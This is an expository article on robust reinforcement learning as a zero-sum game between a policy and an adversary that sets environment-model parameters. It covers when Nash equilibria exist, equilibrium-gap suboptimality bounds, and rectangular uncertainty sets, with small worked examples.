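# Nash equilibria between a policy and adversarial model parameters in robust reinforcement learning: existence and suboptimality bounds

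## What game do a policy and an adversarial environment model play?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Real-world trials are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, so much of the learning takes place in a model of the environment, such as a physics simulator or a neural network that predicts what happens next. Robust reinforcement learning addresses errors in that model by treating training as a game in which one player chooses the decision rule and an adversary chooses the model's parameters to make the rule do badly. The standard solution to such a game is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only its own. Whether an equilibrium exists here, and how good its decision rule is, depends on the exact rules of the game.

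### Policies, kernels and returns

The game is based on a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a probability of each next state given the current state and action. These transition probabilities together form the kernel, P. A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state, and it is stationary if it depends only on the current state.

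A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The return is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

J(π, P) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

If every reward lies between 0 and R_max, the return cannot exceed R_max/(1 − γ). The value function V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards when the process starts in state s.

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, uses an example small enough to solve by hand. There are three states: a start s₀, a good state G and a bad state B. Each visit to G pays 1 and nothing else pays. From G and from B the process always goes back to s₀. In s₀, action a₁ leads to G with probability p and to B otherwise, while action a₂ swaps the two probabilities. A stationary policy therefore comes down to one number x, the probability of playing a₁ in s₀, and the chance of reaching G is

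q = xp + (1 − x)(1 − p).

The values satisfy V(G) = 1 + γV(s₀), V(B) = γV(s₀), and V(s₀) = γ[qV(G) + (1 − q)V(B)]. Solving gives V(s₀) = γq/(1 − γ²). With γ = 0.9, the return from s₀ is about 4.74q, so it depends only on q, the probability of moving from s₀ to G.

### Why a good policy in the model can be a bad one outside it

Suppose past data suggest p = 0.6. In the learned model P̂, the best policy always plays a₁ and has a predicted return of 2.84. If the real p is 0.3, that policy earns only 1.42, while always playing a₂ would have earned 3.32.

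Optimisation picks the policy that looks best in the model, and a policy may look best because the model errs in its favour. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) describes this as the "optimizer's curse", under which a decision-maker should expect disappointment on average, and adds that in sequential problems the error causes harm at every stage. When the model is learned, the problem is usually called model exploitation. *RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) attributes it to gaps in the data. The model is bound to be wrong for some state-action pairs missing from the dataset, and a policy trained in the model can drift towards those pairs.

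*Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) constructs a problem with only two possible kernels, in which the optimal policy for the first has a worst-case return lower than the best achievable one by an amount of order 1/(1 − γ). No gap between two policies can be of a larger order, since returns are at most R_max/(1 − γ), so in this sense the optimised policy is no safer than an arbitrary one.

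### Who chooses what, and when

The robust answer is to choose the policy by its worst case. Let θ stand for the numbers the adversary sets, P_θ for the kernel they produce, and J(π, θ) for the return of π in that kernel. The objective is

max over π of min over θ of J(π, θ).

The policy player first commits to a policy. The adversary sees this policy and then sets the model parameters θ to minimise the return. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss.

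In the three-state example, suppose the adversary can set p anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. It minimizes the return by choosing 0.3 against "always a₁", which gives 1.42, and 0.9 against "always a₂", which gives 0.47. If the policy instead tosses a fair coin to choose between the actions, q is one half for every p, so the return is always 2.37, which is the max-min value.

The coin helps the policy player only because the adversary knows the policy's probabilities but not how the coin will land. If the adversary could see the action before setting p, it would set p to 0.3 after a₁ and to 0.9 after a₂, and the policy player could do no better than 1.42. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) give a similar case in their survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, where the agent's reward falls from 75 to 55 once the adversary observes the action. They note that authors often don't state what they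 assume the adversary can observe.

The order of commitment can also matter. If the adversary goes first in the three-state example, it chooses p = 0.5 and the value is still 2.37. But if only p = 0.3 and p = 0.9 are available, an adversary that goes first does best with p = 0.3, the policy player responds with a₂, and the return is 3.32, compared with 2.37 when the policy player goes first.

### What the adversary may choose

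The max-min formula does not specify which values θ can take, and without a limit the adversary would choose the most hostile environment possible. There are three common set-ups.

In the classical game, the adversary can pick any transition kernel from a fixed uncertainty set without penalty. In Grand-Clément's basic case, the set contains every kernel whose entries all lie within some ε of the estimate P̂, with a larger ε where data are scarce. Much of the theory depends on how the set links the adversary's choices in different states, a property called rectangularity.

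A second set-up drops the boundary and charges a price. The adversary may choose any kernel, but it minimises

J(π, θ) + λ·D(P_θ, P̂),

where D measures distance from the learned model and the model penalty weight λ sets the price. A larger λ makes a weaker adversary. Take the policy "always a₁" and the penalty λ(p − 0.6)². With λ = 10 the adversary moves p from 0.6 down to about 0.36, and with λ = 100 only to about 0.58.

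In the third, θ denotes the weights of a neural network that predicts the next state. Rigter and colleagues train such a network to lower the policy's value while still predicting the recorded transitions accurately. The adversary sets the weights, and either a hard constraint or a penalty can limit its choice. An adversary that picks kernels directly can alter a single entry, whereas changing a network's weights usually shifts its predictions in many states at once. The return may also be a much more complicated function of the weights than of the transition probabilities.

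### From operations research to learned models

The game is older than modern reinforcement learning. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games, in which two players jointly control a random process. Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, treated unknown transition probabilities both as a game and in a Bayesian way. They gave algorithms for the max-min case and its optimistic counterpart, max-max. According to Grand-Clément, they also noticed the connection to Shapley's games.

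For some time afterwards, the uncertainty sets were polytopes, regions bounded by flat faces. *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities* (White and Eldeib, 1994) described each row of probabilities by a finite number of linear inequalities, which suited confidence limits and even verbal statements of likelihood. Ou and Bi regard these sets as hard to compute with and prone to overcautious policies. They date the modern form of the subject to 2005, when Garud Iyengar and, independently, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui used statistical distances to define the sets. Both papers also extended value iteration, the standard method for solving a Markov decision process, to the robust case, and both relied on rectangularity. Hardness proofs, including one by Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem in 2013, showed that without some such structure the problem is NP-hard,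 meaning that no efficient general algorithm is likely to exist.

Deep reinforcement learning came to the idea through robotics. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) wanted policies that would still work when moved from a simulator to a real robot. Listing every possible difference between the two seemed hopeless to them, so they trained a second agent to push the simulated robot off balance, and alternated between improving the robot's policy and the second agent's. Rigter and colleagues (2022) kept the alternation but used the learned environment model itself as the opponent, instead of a second agent.

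### A push at every step is not a wrong parameter

It is easy to read that last change as a matter of engineering. It is also a change of player.

In Pinto and colleagues' game, the policy and the adversary both observe the state and act at every time step. On the Hopper task, a simulated one-legged robot, the adversary applies a force to the foot, following its own policy, so each push can depend on the robot's current state. The justification is that modelling errors act like extra forces. Too much friction, for instance, acts like a force against the direction of motion. But not every sequence of forces corresponds to a modelling error. The adversary can push left now and right a moment later, which no single wrong friction coefficient would do.

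Two of Grand-Clément's examples show how much it can matter whether the adversary can change p between visits. In the three-state process, let p be either 0 or 1. If the adversary must fix p at the start, the policy player can learn it by choosing its first action at random and seeing whether the process moves to G or B. From then on it knows which action is right. With γ = 0.9 this earns 4.29, against 2.37 for the best stationary policy. If the adversary may reset p at every visit, earlier visits don't reveal the next p, and the most that any policy can guarantee is 2.37.

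The other example has two states and a single action, so the policy has no choice. The reward is 1 for staying in the same state and 0 for moving. The adversary controls one number, the probability that the next state is the first one, and this number applies in both states. By switching it between 0 and 1 at each step, the adversary can make the process change state every time, so the return is 0. If the adversary can set the number only once, the lowest return it can force with γ = 0.9 is about 4.99.

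The gap in the second example arises because the same number applies to both states. If the adversary could choose separately in each state, it could fix "always leave" in both and reach 0 without switching. Grand-Clément proves a general version of this result. If the policy is stationary and the uncertainty set is closed and lets the adversary choose independently in each state, an adversary that chooses at every step can do no more harm than one that chooses once. Parameters shared by all states, such as a friction coefficient or a vector of network weights, do not generally allow this independent choice.

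A result about an adversary that acts at each step may not hold for one that sets shared parameters once. Pinto and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that max-min and min-max are equal in their stepwise game, and hence that an equilibrium value exists, but this does not prove that one exists when the adversary sets shared parameters once. Rigter and colleagues describe their network as a kind of policy that observes a state and action and "plays" the next state and reward. That description is accurate if the network is flexible enough to adjust each prediction separately, but only approximate for a smaller network.

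### Two problems called "the original problem"

Papers on these games often measure a policy by how far it falls short of the best policy for the target problem, but the target problem is not the same in every paper.

The policy could maximize either its worst-case return, which is its lowest return over the uncertainty set, or its return J(π, P°) in the true environment, whose kernel is P°. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* judges policies by their worst-case return. The guarantee that Rigter and colleagues cite for their approach concerns return in the true environment.

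In the three-state example, suppose the uncertainty set again runs from p = 0.3 to p = 0.9 and the true value is 0.9.

| Policy in s₀ | Lowest return over the set | Return in the true environment |
|---|---|---|
| Always a₁ | 1.42 | 4.26 |
| Fair coin | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Always a₂ | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The fair coin is optimal for the worst-case problem, but in the true environment it falls 1.89 short of the best policy, which is to always play a₁. That policy falls 0.95 short of the fair coin in the worst case. A proof that a method finds a nearly optimal policy means little unless we know whether the policy is nearly optimal for the worst-case problem or in the true environment.

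If the uncertainty set contains the true kernel P°, a policy's return in the true environment is at least its worst-case return over the set. Grand-Clément gives a statistical version of this guarantee. If a set built from data contains the true kernel with probability 95%, the policy's true return is at least its worst-case return with at least that probability. This lower bound does not show how much better another policy would have done.

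Sometimes all policies have the same worst-case return, so that return can't be used to choose between them. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one action reaches a rewarding state with probability ξ and a second action reaches it with probability 2ξ, where the adversary may set ξ anywhere from 0 to 0.5. If the adversary sets ξ = 0, every policy earns nothing, so every policy is optimal in the worst case. But if the true ξ is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, always taking the second action returns 6.21, while always taking the first returns 4.50. Abate and colleagues propose breaking such ties by discarding any worst-case optimal policy if another policy does at least as well under every model in the adversary's set and better under at least one. They prove that at least one policy always remains when the adversary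 chooses independently in each state. In their example, it is the policy that always takes the second action.

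## What is an approximate equilibrium, and what does it guarantee?

In symbols, a policy π and a parameter choice θ form an exact Nash equilibrium if

J(π′, θ) ≤ J(π, θ) ≤ J(π, θ′) for every policy π′ and every parameter choice θ′.

The left-hand inequality makes π a best response to θ, since no other policy achieves a higher return in the environment P_θ. The right-hand inequality makes θ a best response to π, since no other parameters give π a lower return. Mathematicians also call such a pair a saddle point.

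Algorithms rarely land on an exact equilibrium, and in some very small games they cannot even write one down.

### A small game with an irrational equilibrium

Grand-Clément gives an example with two states and γ = 1/2. In the start state, the policy plays action a₁ with probability x and a₂ otherwise. The adversary sets a number p between 0 and 1. Action a₁ leads to the second state with probability p, and a₂ leads there with probability 1 − p. If the move fails, the process stays in the start state, earns nothing and tries again. Once in the second state, the process never leaves. Counting all later rewards, getting there is worth 1 by way of a₁ and 2 by way of a₂. The return J therefore satisfies

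J = xp + 2(1 − x)(1 − p) + ½[x(1 − p) + (1 − x)p]J,

and solving for J gives

J(x, p) = 2[xp + 2(1 − x)(1 − p)] / [1 + xp + (1 − x)(1 − p)].

For a fixed x, the return is a ratio of two linear functions of p, so it either rises throughout, falls throughout or stays constant as p increases. The adversary can therefore always minimize the return by choosing p = 0 or p = 1. The return is 4(1 − x)/(2 − x) at p = 0 and 2x/(1 + x) at p = 1. As x increases, the first falls and the second rises, so the policy player maximizes its worst-case return where the two are equal. Setting them equal gives x² + 2x − 2 = 0, so x = √3 − 1, or about 0.732, and the return is about 0.845.

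Swapping x and p leaves the formula for J unchanged, so the same calculation for the adversary gives p = √3 − 1. If either player keeps to this solution, J is 0.845 whatever the other does, so both players are indifferent.

Grand-Clément uses the example to show that an optimal policy may need irrational probabilities even when the problem can be described entirely with whole numbers. A computer that stores finitely many digits can only approximate such probabilities.

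### Deviation gains and the equilibrium gap

The natural measure of closeness is what each player could still gain by switching to a best response:

ε_π = sup over π′ of J(π′, θ) − J(π, θ)

ε_θ = J(π, θ) − inf over θ′ of J(π, θ′)

Here "sup" means the maximum, or the level that returns approach if no choice reaches a maximum, and "inf" is the same for the minimum. Neither gain can be negative. When they are added, J(π, θ) cancels, leaving the equilibrium gap:

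ε_opt = ε_π + ε_θ = sup over π′ of J(π′, θ) − inf over θ′ of J(π, θ′).

The gap is zero exactly when the pair is an equilibrium.

Suppose training on the two-state game stops at x = 0.70 and p = 0.75, where the return is 0.844. The policy player's best response is x = 1, which raises the return to 0.857, so ε_π is about 0.013. The adversary's best response is p = 1, which lowers the return to 0.824, so ε_θ is about 0.020. The gap is about 0.034.

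The term "ε-approximate equilibrium" has two common definitions. *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) requires the gap to be at most ε. The other definition requires each gain separately to be at most ε. The pair above is a 0.034-equilibrium by the first definition and a 0.020-equilibrium by the second. A pair that meets the second definition can have a gap as large as 2ε. This factor of two can matter because the paper's algorithm, built for games where both players act at every step, needs a number of training episodes that grows as 1/ε², so halving ε quadruples the number of episodes.

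ε is in units of return, so its size is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of returns. If rewards are at most 1, ε = 0.5 is 25% of the largest possible return when γ = 0.5, but 0.5% when γ = 0.99.

The term "duality gap" has two meanings. Sorin (2022), in *Value and Equilibrium*, uses it only for the min-max value minus the max-min value, which is a single number for the whole game. Much of the machine-learning literature uses it for ε_opt, which varies from pair to pair and which Sorin calls the "gap function". A game can have a duality gap of zero in Sorin's sense while a particular pair is far from equilibrium.

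### Why a small gap means a good worst case

W(π) is the worst-case return of π, also called its robust value, and C(θ) is the highest return that any policy can earn against θ. The gap is C(θ) − W(π).

Take any policy at all. Its worst-case return is no more than what it earns against θ, and that is no more than C(θ). So C(θ) is at least as large as every policy's robust value, and hence at least as large as the max-min value. Subtracting W(π) from both sides gives

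max-min value − W(π) ≤ C(θ) − W(π) = ε_opt.

The policy's robust value is within ε_opt of the best achievable. The proof doesn't assume continuity, convexity, rectangularity or the existence of an exact equilibrium, so it also holds when θ is a vector of neural-network weights.

If the gap is zero, the policy is exactly optimal for the worst-case problem. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty et al., 2023) proves this special case for an agent facing an attacker who partly controls another agent. *Policy Learning for Robust Markov Decision Process with a Mismatched Generative Model* (Li, Ren et al., 2022) uses it to turn a robust decision problem into a search for an equilibrium.

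In the two-state game, the policy x = 0.70 has a robust value of 0.824, which is about 0.022 below the max-min value of 0.845 and within the bound of 0.034. The remaining 0.012 of that bound is the adversary's shortfall, because p = 0.75 caps the return at 0.857 when a better choice would cap it at 0.845. Liu, Yu and colleagues split the gap the same way, into each player's distance from the value of the game.

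The deviation gains split the same total differently, into 0.013 for the policy and 0.020 for the adversary. The adversary can lower the return by at most 0.020, but the policy is 0.022 short of the best. So ε_θ alone does not bound the shortfall, even here, where both players are close to equilibrium.

The guarantee depends on the game being zero-sum. Sorin recalls a two-by-two game, due to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, that is not zero-sum. In its only equilibrium, the first player plays its two actions with equal probability and has an expected payoff of 2/3. If the opponent departs from the equilibrium, that strategy may earn only 1/2. Playing the actions with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3 instead guarantees an expected payoff of 2/3 whatever the opponent does.

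### Why both gains must be small

The two-state game also has pairs in which one player has nothing to gain and the policy is still terrible.

| x | p | Return | ε_π | ε_θ | Gap | Shortfall in robust value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.732 | 0.732 | 0.845 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.844 | 0.013 | 0.020 | 0.034 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 0.732 | 0.845 | 0 | 0.845 | 0.845 | 0.845 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.845 |
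| 0.732 | 1 | 0.845 | 0.155 | 0 | 0.155 | 0 |

In the third row, the adversary plays its equilibrium choice, and every x is a best response, including x = 1, which always plays a₁. But an adversary that sees this policy can set p = 0, after which a₁ never reaches the second state and the return is 0. An algorithm that fixes the adversary at its equilibrium parameters and then optimises the policy perfectly could therefore return x = 1, the least robust policy.

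In the fourth row, by contrast, only the policy player can gain by deviating. The adversary cannot lower the return below 0, so ε_θ is zero, but the policy player could raise the return to 1 by switching to a₁.

The last row shows that the gap can also overstate a policy's suboptimality. The policy is exactly optimal, and the whole gap of 0.155 comes from the adversary's poor choice of kernel. That kernel is a best response to the policy, but the two do not form an equilibrium. Grand-Clément points out that, in general, a worst-case kernel for an optimal policy need not belong to any equilibrium. But if equilibria exist, any max-min policy forms one with any min-max kernel, so the players do not have to coordinate on a particular pair.

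Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues observe that robust training doesn't strictly need an equilibrium, which requires the adversary to be optimal as well. They score a policy by its "exploitability", the negative of its worst-case return. This score is enough to rank policies, but not to tell how much better the best policy would be, since the max-min value is usually unknown. A good θ lets us bound that gap, because C(θ) is an upper bound on the max-min value.

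### When the gap can be made as small as desired

The gap of any pair is the sum of three terms:

ε_opt = [C(θ) − min-max value] + [min-max value − max-min value] + [max-min value − W(π)].

None of the three terms can be negative. The first is nonnegative because no cap the adversary can enforce is below the min-max value, the second because every cap is at least as large as every robust value, and the third because no policy's robust value exceeds the max-min value.

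If the max-min and min-max values differ, every pair has a gap at least as large as the difference, and no amount of training will remove it. If they are equal, the middle term is zero, and the players can choose θ and π separately to make the other two terms, and therefore the gap, as small as they like. Whether the values are equal depends largely on the structure of the adversary's choices. *Two Person Zero-sum Game in Weak Formulation and Path Dependent Bellman-Isaacs Equation* (2012) uses the same reasoning to obtain approximate saddle points in a continuous-time game where exact ones may not exist.

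*Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (2025) proves, for any payoff function on any two sets of choices, that an exact equilibrium exists if and only if the two values are equal and each player has a choice that reaches its value. In the earlier three-state example with γ = 0.9, the return is 4.74 times the probability of reaching the good state. If the adversary can pick any p strictly above 0.6 and up to 0.9, both values are 2.84 and "always a₁" is the best policy. But whichever p the adversary picks, a slightly smaller one would lower the return further, so there is no exact equilibrium. With p = 0.601, the gap is only about 0.005. Grand-Clément excludes such cases by assuming that the set of kernels contains its boundary, and equal values are then enough for an exact equilibrium.

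With only p = 0.3 and p = 0.9 available, the two values for stationary policies were 2.37 and 3.32, so every pair has a gap of at least 0.95. The fair coin paired with p = 0.3 has exactly this gap, although the coin is optimal for the worst-case problem. A gap that does not shrink may therefore be due to either a bad policy or the game itself.

Restricting the policy can also create such a difference. If the policy player in the two-state game cannot randomise, the only choices are x = 0 and x = 1, and both have a robust value of 0. The min-max value is still 0.845, so every pair has a gap of at least 0.845. Li, Ren and colleagues treat policies as deterministic unless they specify otherwise, describe the robust problem as equivalent to finding an equilibrium, and assume access to a solver that returns one. Their reduction is sound only for games in which such an equilibrium exists.

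### Measuring the gap

Computing the cap C(θ) for a fixed θ means solving an ordinary Markov decision process, for which efficient methods exist when the states and actions are few enough to list. Computing W(π) can be far harder. Grand-Clément proves that deciding whether a fixed policy's worst-case return falls below a given number can be NP-hard, even with a convex uncertainty set and only one action. In his construction, the states are points on a map, and the adversary chooses the transitions to delay each return to the start. The lowest possible return reaches a certain threshold exactly when the map has a round trip that visits every point once, and finding such a trip is a well-known hard problem.

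With larger systems, researchers usually freeze the policy and train an adversary against it. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues could find the worst attack on their Kuhn poker agents by searching the whole game tree, because the game is tiny. For simulated sumo-wrestling robots, they had to train an attacker by reinforcement learning. A trained attacker can miss the worst attack, which makes the estimate of W(π) too high. Similarly, an imperfectly trained policy makes the estimate of C(θ) too low. Both errors make the measured gap smaller than the real one, so a small measured gap is evidence of robustness but doesn't prove it.

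A small gap in one game also does not necessarily imply a small gap in another. In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) study language models trained on uncertain human preferences, where the adversary picks the preference probabilities and a competing policy instead of transition probabilities. Because the original game is hard to solve, they replace the strict limit on the adversary with a penalty, and prove that after T steps of their algorithm the gap of this substitute game is of order 1/√T. Together with their bounds on the error from this substitution, this result shows that the policy's shortfall in the original problem is at most the substitute game's gap plus two terms that more training does not reduce. One comes from the penalty and the other from keeping the preference probabilities away from 0 and 1.

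## When is an equilibrium sure to exist?

An exact equilibrium exists when the max-min and min-max values are equal and each player has a choice that reaches its value. The usual proof uses a minimax theorem. Sion's theorem, one of the most general, requires both players' sets of choices to be convex (containing every mixture of any two members) and at least one set to be compact (bounded and containing its boundary). For a continuous payoff, it also requires that a mixture of two policies earn at least as much as the worse of the two, and that a mixture of two kernels give a return no higher than the larger of their two returns. Under these conditions the two values are equal, and if both sets are compact, each player also has a choice that reaches its value.

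The return in a Markov decision process may be neither quasiconcave in the policy nor quasiconvex in the model parameters, so Sion's theorem does not apply to it directly. An equilibrium still exists if the uncertainty set has the right structure.

### Why mixing goes wrong

Grand-Clément gives an example with five states. From the start s₀, action a₁ leads to s₁ and a₂ leads to s₂. In s₁, action a₁ leads to a good state G and a₂ to a bad state B, while in s₂ the actions are reversed. The process then stays in G or B forever, earning 1 per step in G and nothing in B. With γ = 0.9, "always a₁" and "always a₂" both return 8.1. The even mixture of the two policies, which chooses each action with probability 1/2 in every state, reaches G only half the time and returns 4.05.

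The adversary has the same difficulty. Suppose the policy has no choice and the adversary decides where each state leads. Under one kernel, s₀ leads to s₁, s₁ leads to B, and s₂ leads to G. Under another, s₀ leads to s₂, s₂ leads to B, and s₁ leads to G. Both kernels give a return of 0, but their average reaches G half the time and gives a return of 4.05.

In both cases, the return depends on products of probabilities from different states. For a fixed kernel, we can remove these products by describing a policy in terms of how often it visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted, instead of its action probabilities. The return is linear in these frequencies, and the possible frequencies form a convex set. If the adversary chooses only the rewards, the return is also linear in the adversary's choice, so an equilibrium exists for any compact convex set of reward functions. This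 argument does not apply when the adversary chooses transitions, because the set of possible frequencies then changes with the kernel.

### Rectangular uncertainty sets

A stationary policy consists of a separate choice of action probabilities for each state, and any combination of these choices is valid. Under rectangularity, the adversary can also choose the model parameters separately for each state, in any combination.

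An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if it contains exactly the kernels formed by choosing one member of a set P_s independently for each state s. Each member of P_s specifies the transitions out of s under every action. One can test for this property by combining any two kernels in the set, copying the transitions out of some states from one and out of the remaining states from the other. If the set is s-rectangular, it also contains the resulting kernel.

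The set is sa-rectangular if the adversary can also choose separately for each action, from a set P_sa for each state-action pair. Every sa-rectangular set is s-rectangular, but the converse does not hold.

| What the adversary controls | s-rectangular? | sa-rectangular? |
|---|---|---|
| Three-state example, one p for both actions | Yes | No |
| Three-state example, a separate p for each action | Yes | Yes |
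| One probability that applies in two different states | No | No |
| A kernel within a set distance of P̂ in each state | Yes | Usually not |
| A kernel within a set distance of P̂ for each state-action pair | Yes | Yes |
| A kernel within one total distance of P̂, summed over all states | No | No |

With a rectangular uncertainty set and a fixed policy, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Its action in state s is a choice from P_s, and its reward is the negative of the policy player's. If the set is compact, a single kernel is therefore worst for the policy from every starting state, even if the set is not convex.

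### The robust Bellman operator

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the Bellman equation sets the value of each state equal to the best available sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state. The robust version adds the adversary's choice. The robust Bellman operator T takes a vector v, with one number for each state, and returns

(Tv)(s) = max over π(s) of min over P_s of Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a)[r(s,a,s′) + γv(s′)].

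If two vectors differ by at most d in every state, applying T to both leaves them at most γd apart. T is therefore a contraction, so exactly one vector v\* satisfies Tv\* = v\*, and applying T repeatedly from any starting vector converges to v\*.

In the three-state example with p between 0.3 and 0.9 and γ = 0.9, the best worst-case chance of reaching G is one half. The equation for the start state becomes v(s₀) = 0.9[0.5 + 0.9v(s₀)], which gives 2.37, the max-min value found earlier. If we start from zeros and apply T repeatedly, the value at s₀ changes every second round, first to 0.45, then 0.81, then 1.11.

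T is a contraction even when the uncertainty set is not rectangular, but v\* may then be too low because T minimises separately in each state, as if the adversary could combine its choices freely across states.

### The existence theorem

Suppose there are finitely many states and actions, γ is below 1, and the uncertainty set is compact, convex and s-rectangular. Then some stationary policy π\* and some kernel P\* in the set form a Nash equilibrium, and the same pair is an equilibrium from every starting state.

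Policies that remember the past cannot do better than stationary ones against the fixed kernel P\*, because the policy player then faces an ordinary Markov decision process, where some stationary policy is always optimal. Memory doesn't help the adversary either. The earlier result on adversaries that choose at every step covered only stationary policies, but *Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) proves that, under the conditions of the theorem, the max-min value stays the same even when both players can respond to the history.

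### A proof with one small game per state

Grand-Clément traces the first proof to Nilim and El Ghaoui's 2005 paper and to the 2013 paper by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem. The proof applies Sion's theorem to a single step in a single state, which avoids the products of probabilities from different states that appear in the return.

With the vector v\* fixed, each state s defines a one-step game. The policy player chooses π(s), the adversary chooses from P_s, and the payoff is the next reward plus γ times v\* at the next state. This payoff is linear in each player's choice when the other's is held fixed, and both players choose from compact convex sets. By Sion's theorem, the one-step game therefore has an equilibrium, and its value is v\*(s).

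Let the policy π\* and the kernel P\* consist of the equilibrium choices from all the states. P\* belongs to the uncertainty set because the set is s-rectangular. Without that property, combining the separate choices might produce a kernel that the adversary isn't allowed to use.

Under any policy against P\*, the expected next reward plus γv\* at the next state is at most v\* at the current state. Applying this twice shows that the expected discounted rewards over two steps plus γ²v\* at the state reached are also at most v\*, and the same holds for any number of steps. As that number grows, discounting shrinks the last term to zero, leaving the full expected return, so no policy can earn more than v\* against P\*. The same reasoning with the inequalities reversed shows that π\* earns at least v\* against every kernel in the set, so the pair (π\*, P\*) is an equilibrium with value v\*.

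In the three-state example, v\* is 2.37 at s₀, 3.13 at G and 2.13 at B. In the one-step game at s₀, the return is 0.9(2.13 + q), where q is the probability of reaching G. At equilibrium, the policy chooses each of its two actions with probability 0.5 and the adversary chooses p = 0.5. The adversary can choose this value because its set is convex. If it could choose only 0.3 or 0.9, this equilibrium would not exist.

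### A proof by a fixed point of best responses

The second proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, as John Nash did for finite games. Grand-Clément believes that this version for robust problems is new. The theorem applies to a rule F that assigns to each point x of a compact convex set a nonempty, closed and convex subset F(x). If y belongs to F(x) whenever xₙ → x, yₙ → y and yₙ belongs to F(xₙ) for every n, then some point x* belongs to F(x*).

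The natural choice is to let each x be a pair (π, P), and to let F(π, P) be the set of all pairs (π′, P′) where π′ is a best response to P and P′ is a worst-case kernel for π. Then (π, P) is an equilibrium if it belongs to F(π, P).

With ordinary best responses, however, the sets F(x) may not be convex. In the five-state example, "always a₁" and "always a₂" are both best responses, but their even mixture is not. Each policy makes a mistake in a state it never visits. For example, "always a₁" would go to B from s₂, but it never reaches s₂. The mixture visits both s₁ and s₂, so the mistakes lower its return.

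The remedy is to allow only responses that are optimal from every starting state, which Grand-Clément calls uniformly optimal. In the example, such a policy must play a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in s₂, and it may do anything in s₀. In general, a stationary policy is uniformly optimal exactly when it uses only optimal actions in each state. This condition applies to each state separately, so any mixture of uniformly optimal policies is also uniformly optimal.

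The adversary's best responses must also form a convex set, and rectangularity ensures this. Against a fixed policy, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process, so at least one kernel is worst for the policy from every starting state. In each state, the transitions of such kernels minimise a linear function over the convex set P_s, so they form a convex set too. The limit condition holds because values change continuously with the policy and the kernel. Kakutani's theorem then guarantees that an equilibrium exists.

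This proof shows that an equilibrium exists but doesn't give a way to find it. The first proof is more useful for computation because applying T repeatedly approximates v\*, and solving the one-step games then gives a policy.

### Separate choices for each action

If the set is sa-rectangular, the theorem no longer needs convexity, and the optimal policy can be deterministic. The adversary can find the worst transitions for each action on its own, without knowing how often the policy takes that action. The robust Bellman operator reduces to

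(Tv)(s) = maxₐ min over P_sa of Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a)[r(s,a,s′) + γv(s′)].

The policy player picks the action with the best worst case. In the one-step game, the adversary loses nothing by committing first, because it would choose the same transitions either way. Neither player needs to randomize, so gaps in the uncertainty set don't prevent an equilibrium.

Suppose the adversary in the three-state example can set p separately for each action, anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. It then makes the same choices as when it could see the action first, and the return is again 1.42. Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille generalize this equivalence by rewriting any sa-rectangular problem as a turn-based game in which the adversary moves after seeing the action.

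With a single p for both actions, the set is s-rectangular but not sa-rectangular, and randomising raises the guaranteed return from 1.42 to 2.37. The equilibrium kernel must make the policy player indifferent between the actions it mixes, which is why p = 0.5. Grand-Clément also shows that a policy never needs to mix more than dim(P_s) + 1 actions in state s. If a single number controls all the transitions out of a state, two actions are enough, however many are available.

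He also shows that, for a compact s-rectangular set that is not convex, an equilibrium in stationary policies exists exactly when adding all the missing mixtures to the set does not lower the min-max value. Adding them never changes the max-min value for stationary policies. If the set is sa-rectangular, the min-max value never falls either, so an equilibrium always exists.

### Average reward instead of discounting

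Some problems have no natural discount factor, and the goal is instead to maximise the long-run average reward per step. The last step of the first proof then fails because the contribution of the distant future no longer shrinks to zero.

For compact sa-rectangular sets, Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille prove that a stationary deterministic policy is still optimal in the worst case. But a worst-case kernel may not exist, so an exact equilibrium is not guaranteed. For compact convex s-rectangular sets, which guarantee an equilibrium under discounting, there may be no optimal policy, or the only optimal policies may depend on the history.

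*Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* (2025) gives a sufficient condition for an equilibrium when the optimal average reward is the same from every starting state. If one solution satisfies two versions of the Bellman equation, one for each order of play, the max-min and min-max values are equal. If each player also has a choice that attains its optimum, the resulting pair is a Nash equilibrium. This condition has to be checked for each problem, whereas the discounted theorem requires checking only the uncertainty set.

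### What rectangularity costs

Modelling errors in different states are often linked, because a parameter such as a friction coefficient applies in every state. A rectangular set lets the adversary combine the worst errors for different states, even when those errors could not occur together. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018) object in *Robust Markov Decision Process* that this can make policies very cautious, especially when a few common factors drive all the transitions.

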